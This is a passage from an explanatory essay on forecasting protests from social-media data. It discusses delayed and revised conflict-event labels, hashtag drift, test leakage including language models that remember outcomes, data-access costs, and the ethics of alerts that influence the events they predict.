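| Saturday | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Sunday | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The forecast rises on Wednesday because people are tweeting about the strike. The model has not changed, since its newest label that week is for 31 January. In a retrospective test with the May labels, repeating the previous day's label would catch three of the four strike days, but forecasters did not have that label in March.

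Scored against the April labels, the week's forecast has a Brier score of 0.21, and Thursday's alert is a false alarm. Against the May labels, the same forecast improves to 0.18, and the alert becomes a hit. The May labels are better for scoring because they are closer to what happened. But a fair test has to train the model on the labels as they stood on each day, errors included, so researchers need a dated copy of every release.

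The April update also trains the model to associate Wednesday's many strike tweets with a quiet day afterward. To correct this in May, the forecasters need Wednesday's word counts as well as the new label for Thursday. A method that discards its data after one pass can't make the correction.

### How late real labels are

*Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* uses copies of ACLED's data downloaded every Sunday from June 2024 to June 2025 to track when each African event first appeared. The release of 30 June 2024 had 445 events for the week beginning 17 June, but by December the count for that week had risen to 870. Anyone who took the June figure as complete would have thought that conflict had fallen by about half.

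More than half of the events appeared in the database within two weeks, about 84 per cent within 20 weeks and about 90 per cent within 100 weeks. Some of the very late ones came from bulk uploads of old events. Protests appeared faster than other kinds of event, perhaps because organisers seek publicity. This speed helps unrest forecasting. The delays also depended on the country. Compared with closed autocracies, the rate at which missing events entered the database was about 19 per cent lower in electoral autocracies and about 19 per cent higher in democracies. In Sudan, a riot was most likely to appear soon after it happened, whereas in Cameroon the chance that a still-missing riot would appear rose as the weeks passed.

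A recent count of zero events is therefore weaker evidence of calm than an old one, just as a zero from a remote town is weaker evidence than a zero from the capital. A model that treats recent and old zeros alike will underestimate the risk of unrest indicated by the newest tweets.

Epidemiologists correct for a similar problem with nowcasting, which uses past reporting delays to estimate how many cases are still missing. The ACLED study is meant as groundwork for nowcasting conflict data. According to the study, the bias is negligible in retrospective work with curated data. This holds for studies of past events, but a retrospective test of a daily forecaster must recreate the delays, or the model will train on labels that did not exist on the day of the forecast.

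### Hashtags that come and go

Drift is a change over time in how tweets relate to events. Zhao and colleagues give an example from Mexico, where the most significant protest keyword in August 2012 was #YoSoy132, the hashtag of a movement against electoral fraud. By the beginning of 2013, the most popular was #CNTE, for a national teachers' organisation that opposed an education reform. A model that gave #YoSoy132 a large weight would have forecast calm as that hashtag's count fell, even though teachers were protesting.

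This change fell close to the boundary between the study's training data (July to December 2012) and its test data (January to May 2013). Adding counts based on dynamic query expansion, which finds each day's new protest vocabulary, raised the basic joint model's F-measure in Mexico from 0.57 to 0.70. This gain is consistent with the change of hashtags having hurt the keyword model. But adding the same counts lowered the F-measure in Brazil, Paraguay and Venezuela.

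Some hashtags fall out of use before any label arrives. In *Online Spatial Event Forecasting in Microblogs*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2016) trace #9N, the name of a Venezuelan protest planned for 9 November 2013. The hashtag rose from almost nothing to about 1,000 tweets on 3 November and over 6,000 on 9 November, then fell below 200 after 11 November. Given the delivery date in the example above, the label for 9 November would arrive on 10 December, too late for any model to learn a weight for #9N while people were still using it. A program could still have recognised the hashtag's form, a day followed by the initial of a month.

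EMBERS did not recognise this form a year later, when Mexicans used #1DMx to announce protests for 1 December 2014. Muthiah and colleagues found the cause only afterward, by checking the tweets by hand. The system's performance had already varied that autumn, which an average over the three months would hide. It forecast the first rise in protests over the 43 missing students about three days ahead, but predicted too few for the peak on 8 October and missed bursts on 13 and 22 October. It then caught the bursts of 29 October and early November, and its forecasts were highest around the national protests of 20 November.

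In March 2015, EMBERS detected the start of the protests in Brazil but not their sudden growth. The failure came from the translated Portuguese rules in HeidelTime, its new date-reading tool. The team had switched to HeidelTime because it supported more languages than the old tool and was still being actively developed. The developers later added and corrected rules with help from language experts, and tested them extensively on old data.

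In a monthly score, this fault would look just like drift. Retraining would have been the wrong remedy, since the model would have learned to rely less on announced dates in Brazil only because the software couldn't read them. A daily count of the dates found in Portuguese text would probably have dropped as soon as the tool changed, and the team could have checked it without waiting for labels from the GSR.

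### A model of protest stages

The 2016 method is meant to handle drift by separating words that belong to one protest from words that recur in many. It is a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each city passes through unobserved stages, such as complaint, planning and a call to protest. The stage affects the topics people tweet about and the share of tweets about unrest, both inside the city and elsewhere. The method treats names and hashtags as specific to each sequence of days, so it can detect a call to protest from common words like "please" and "come on" even if the hashtag is new.

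The researchers train one model on sequences that led to an event and another on sequences that did not. A new sequence triggers an alert if the first model, combined with the city's past rate of events, fits it sufficiently better than the second. The method forecasts events for the next day, whereas dynamic query expansion in its original form only detects them.

Each model has a batch version, which goes through all past sequences repeatedly, and an online version, which adjusts its estimates with each new sequence:

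new estimate = (1 − γ) × old estimate + γ × value from the new sequence

The value of γ determines how quickly old sequences lose influence in the online version. If γ stays at 0.1, the influence of an old sequence halves about every seven updates. If γ is 1 for the first sequence, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, all sequences count equally. The printed algorithm starts γ at 0.5 but includes no rule for changing it.

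The researchers trained the models on Mexican tweets from January and February 2013 and tested them from March to 1 June. A forecast had to match both the city and the date. One variant used bell curves for the shares of unrest tweets, and the other used Poisson distributions for the counts.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, batch | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Bell curve, online | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
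| Poisson, batch | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Poisson, online | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| City's past rate | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Online updating lowered one variant's F-measure by 0.19 and raised the other's by 0.04. The test provides little evidence about drift, because the teachers' movement was already prominent during training and the whole period lasted only five months.

The past-rate baseline is useful, but weaker than it needs to be. It predicts yes or no at random, in proportion to each city's past events. In a city with events on half of all days, these random predictions would have an F-measure of 0.50, while always predicting yes would score 0.67. Always predicting yes in the busiest cities might therefore have matched the online versions.

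Online updating also saved little time. Training on 300 sequences took about 1,000 seconds for the batch version and about 150 for the online version, and a forecaster can easily spare the extra quarter of an hour a day. The online version needs a label showing whether each new sequence led to an event before it can update the right model, but the algorithm goes straight to the next sequence without waiting for that label.

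### Forgetting on purpose

A simpler way to handle drift is a sliding window, where the model trains only on the most recent days, for example the last 90. For a linear model with squared error, the training data matter only through two totals:

A = Σ x xᵀ and b = Σ x y

Here x is the list of word counts for a day and y is the next day's label. To move the window, a forecaster adds the newest labelled day to both totals, subtracts the oldest and solves for the weights again. This gives the same weights as fitting the model without the oldest day.

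Neural networks have no such totals, so removing a day's data exactly requires retraining from scratch. *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift* (2026) proposes an approximation that removes the influence of outdated data and then adapts the model to new data. According to its theoretical analysis, this can come close to the results of full retraining with much less computation, under certain assumptions. The method is for data streams in general, and its value for unrest forecasts has yet to be tested.

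Late labels reduce the number of labelled days in a window. With a monthly record delivered on the 10th, the newest label is between about 10 and 40 days old, so a 90-day window contains only 50 to 80 labelled days. A short window also excludes the previous occurrence of any annual event, such as the inauguration anniversary behind #1DMx.

### How the future gets into a test

Leakage means that a model is tested using information it could not have had at the time of the forecast. Random splits are the easiest case to recognise. If researchers randomly assign 70 per cent of days to training, there is a 91 per cent chance (1 − 0.3²) that at least one of the days next to a given test day is in the training data. A model tested on 8 November could then have learned that #9N signals unrest from the label for 9 November, which a real forecaster would not yet have had.

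Splitting by date prevents this, but information can still leak through the labels. A researcher who downloads ACLED today and trains a model on events up to June 2024 is using events that ACLED added months later. The researcher can't filter these out by date of entry, because ACLED's timestamp changes whenever someone edits any part of a record. The delay study could measure when events first appeared only because its authors had saved a copy of the database every week.

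A keyword list can also leak information about which movements would later grow. Someone compiling Mexican protest terms now will probably include #CNTE and #1DMx because those protests became famous. The 2016 study avoided a similar problem with its tweet filter, which was trained on tweets that people had labelled up to February 2013, just before the test began. A dated keyword list drawn up before the test period would serve the same purpose.

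### Language models that have read the outcome

Language models make leakage harder to prevent because their training data may include news reports about the events in the test. If a researcher gives a current model only tweets from 30 November 2014 and asks whether there will be protests in Mexico City the next day, the model may have been trained on reports of those protests. Telling the model to ignore later knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge, and hiding the date may not help if the tweets mention the missing students.

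Let k be the share of test questions whose outcome the model remembers, and a its accuracy on the rest. Its measured accuracy is then

k + (1 − k)a

With k = 0.3 and a = 0.7, the model scores 79 per cent, although its forecasting accuracy is 70 per cent. The model has also probably memorised large protests better than small ones, because they get more coverage. It could therefore seem especially good at predicting historic uprisings, which are the hardest events to forecast in practice.

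Researchers can keep a model from seeing the outcomes by testing it only on events after its training data end and blocking web searches that could return articles published after the forecast date. But event records are least complete for the newest events, so researchers must either score the forecasts soon, against a record with many gaps, or wait until the model they tested is out of date.

The safest approach is to deliver forecasts before the events, as EMBERS did. ACLED does something similar with its Conflict Alert System. According to ACLED's *FAQ*, it publishes monthly forecasts of political violence in every country up to six months ahead, with accuracy figures for earlier forecasts. These forecasts are by country and month, though, so they don't test whether anyone can predict the city and day of an event.

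### What researchers can still obtain

The tweets and labels needed to repeat the older studies have both become harder to get. In February 2026, X (formerly Twitter) moved its data service to pay-per-use pricing and kept free access only for public-utility apps (Roboin, *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued*, 2026). The previous paid plans had cost a flat $200 or $5,000 (Duong, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, 2026). The new pricing has no monthly minimum, and prices may differ between recent posts and the full archive (X, *How billing works*).

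The most specific figures come from companies that sell related data services, so they should be treated with some caution. Xpoz's *Understanding Twitter API Pricing Tiers and Alternatives* (2026) lists a price of $0.005 per post and states that searching the full archive requires upgraded access or an enterprise contract, which starts at $42,000 a month. TweetScout's *What the X (Twitter) API Actually Costs in 2026* reports a limit of two million posts a month. The next table applies these figures to two earlier studies.

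| Tweets to collect | Number | Cost | Time at the monthly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 multi-task study, four countries | 161 million | $805,000 | Over 6 years |
| 2016 study, Mexico | 32.5 million | $162,000 | 16 months |
| 2016 study, relevant tweets only | 57,856 | $289 | Under a month |

The last row shows how much depends on the method. The researchers found the relevant tweets by running a classifier on the whole collection, and their model also needs the total number of tweets in each city. The data would be cheap if a search could find just the relevant tweets, but a keyword search would miss some and add irrelevant ones, so a study using one would be new rather than a repetition. For SMART, the research group's dataset of daily keyword counts gets around this problem, although nobody can use it to look for new hashtags.

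ACLED changed its access rules in 2025. ACLED now assigns each user to one of four levels, usually through the email address of their institution:

| Level | Data |
|---|---|
| Open | Weekly totals by province or state |
| Research | Individual events after 12 months, plus the weekly totals |
| Partner | Individual events, updated weekly |
| Enterprise | Individual events, updated weekly with faster delivery |

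An academic at the Research level can still repeat a study of past events, such as the 42-country test by Chinta and colleagues. A live daily test is much harder, because D is now a year. If a language model forecasts unrest in particular cities in December 2026, the researcher must wait until December 2027 to score the forecast. The weekly totals arrive sooner, but they don't show the city or day of a protest. An academic at this level also couldn't repeat the study of reporting delays, because nearly all the delays it measured would be over before the events became visible.

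ACLED's *End User License Agreement (EULA)* (2025) bars users from training or testing machine learning models in ways that create a substitute for ACLED's products or let others extract its data. ACLED's *Content Usage Terms* (2025) extends this to academic and experimental work. These terms don't ban all forecasting research, but ACLED publishes its own forecasts, so the line between a research model and a substitute may be unclear, and ACLED reserves the right to decide.

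Two other conditions affect replication because they make it difficult to keep a public archive of dated releases, which a fair test with delayed labels requires. Published material must not allow anyone to reconstruct the data, which could rule out sharing a full table of city-day labels. ACLED can also end a licence if the user has not used the data for three months in a row, and the user must then delete the data unless ACLED agrees otherwise.

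### When a warning changes the event

An alert can also affect the event it forecasts. Suppose a system issues 100 alerts, each with an 80 per cent chance of being followed by a protest if nobody reacts. Officials act on half of the alerts and prevent half of the protests that would have followed them. Of the 80 expected protests, 20 never happen, so measured precision falls from 80 to 60 per cent. More generally, if officials act on a share a of alerts and each action prevents an expected protest with probability c, precision falls from q to q(1 − ac).

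The 20 prevented protests look the same as false alarms in the event record. If the model then trains on these labels, it will learn that announcements are a poor predictor of unrest wherever officials respond to them. It may stop issuing useful alerts, and the protests may return.

Muthiah and colleagues note that videos of police brutality can set off protests, so sending police in response to a weak alert could also cause the unrest it predicted. The alert would then count as a success. This probably did not distort EMBERS's results much, because its alerts went to IARPA and MITRE, not to the governments concerned.

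A team could measure how its warnings affect events by delivering a random half of its alerts and sealing the rest until after the predicted dates. If 80 per cent of sealed alerts and 60 per cent of delivered ones matched an event, the estimated effect would be a drop of 20 percentage points. Withholding warnings of violence would be hard to justify, though, and officials might act on tweets they had read themselves even when an alert was sealed.

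Muthiah and colleagues regard civil unrest as a useful way for citizens to tell governments what they want. Elections are rarely about a single issue and answering a poll takes no effort, whereas people who march show that they care enough to go to some trouble. The researchers argue that governments could get the same information from forecasts with less disruption. A government that responds to a grievance in time may prevent the protest and spare everyone lost working hours, policing costs and the risk that a violent minority takes over the march.

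To guard against abuse, they want transparent and accountable institutions, not a ban on the research. They also see a possible benefit under dictatorships. They say authoritarian rulers often fall for lack of credible information about what citizens feel, and better information might encourage a negotiated transition like those in Chile, Brazil and Mexico.

Protests are informative because they take effort and carry risk. If governments began to make concessions whenever a planned march appeared in a forecast, groups could win concessions by announcing marches they didn't intend to hold. Officials would then learn less from announcements about what people care about, and the announcements would also be less useful for forecasting.

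The argument about dictatorships depends on the assumption that a ruler who learns of discontent will prefer to negotiate. An alert could also help the police arrest organisers the day before a protest. EMBERS generated a short summary for each alert, and the published example, for a protest in Caracas on 18 February 2014, lists the opposition leader Leopoldo López among the "major players". One of its models used statistics on Tor, software for browsing anonymously, so even attempts to avoid surveillance could contribute to a forecast.

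Much of the precision in these forecasts is unnecessary for addressing a grievance. A minister can learn from a monthly national summary that teachers are angry about wages. The exact city and day are useful to an embassy or a hospital, but police also need these details to stop a march before it starts.
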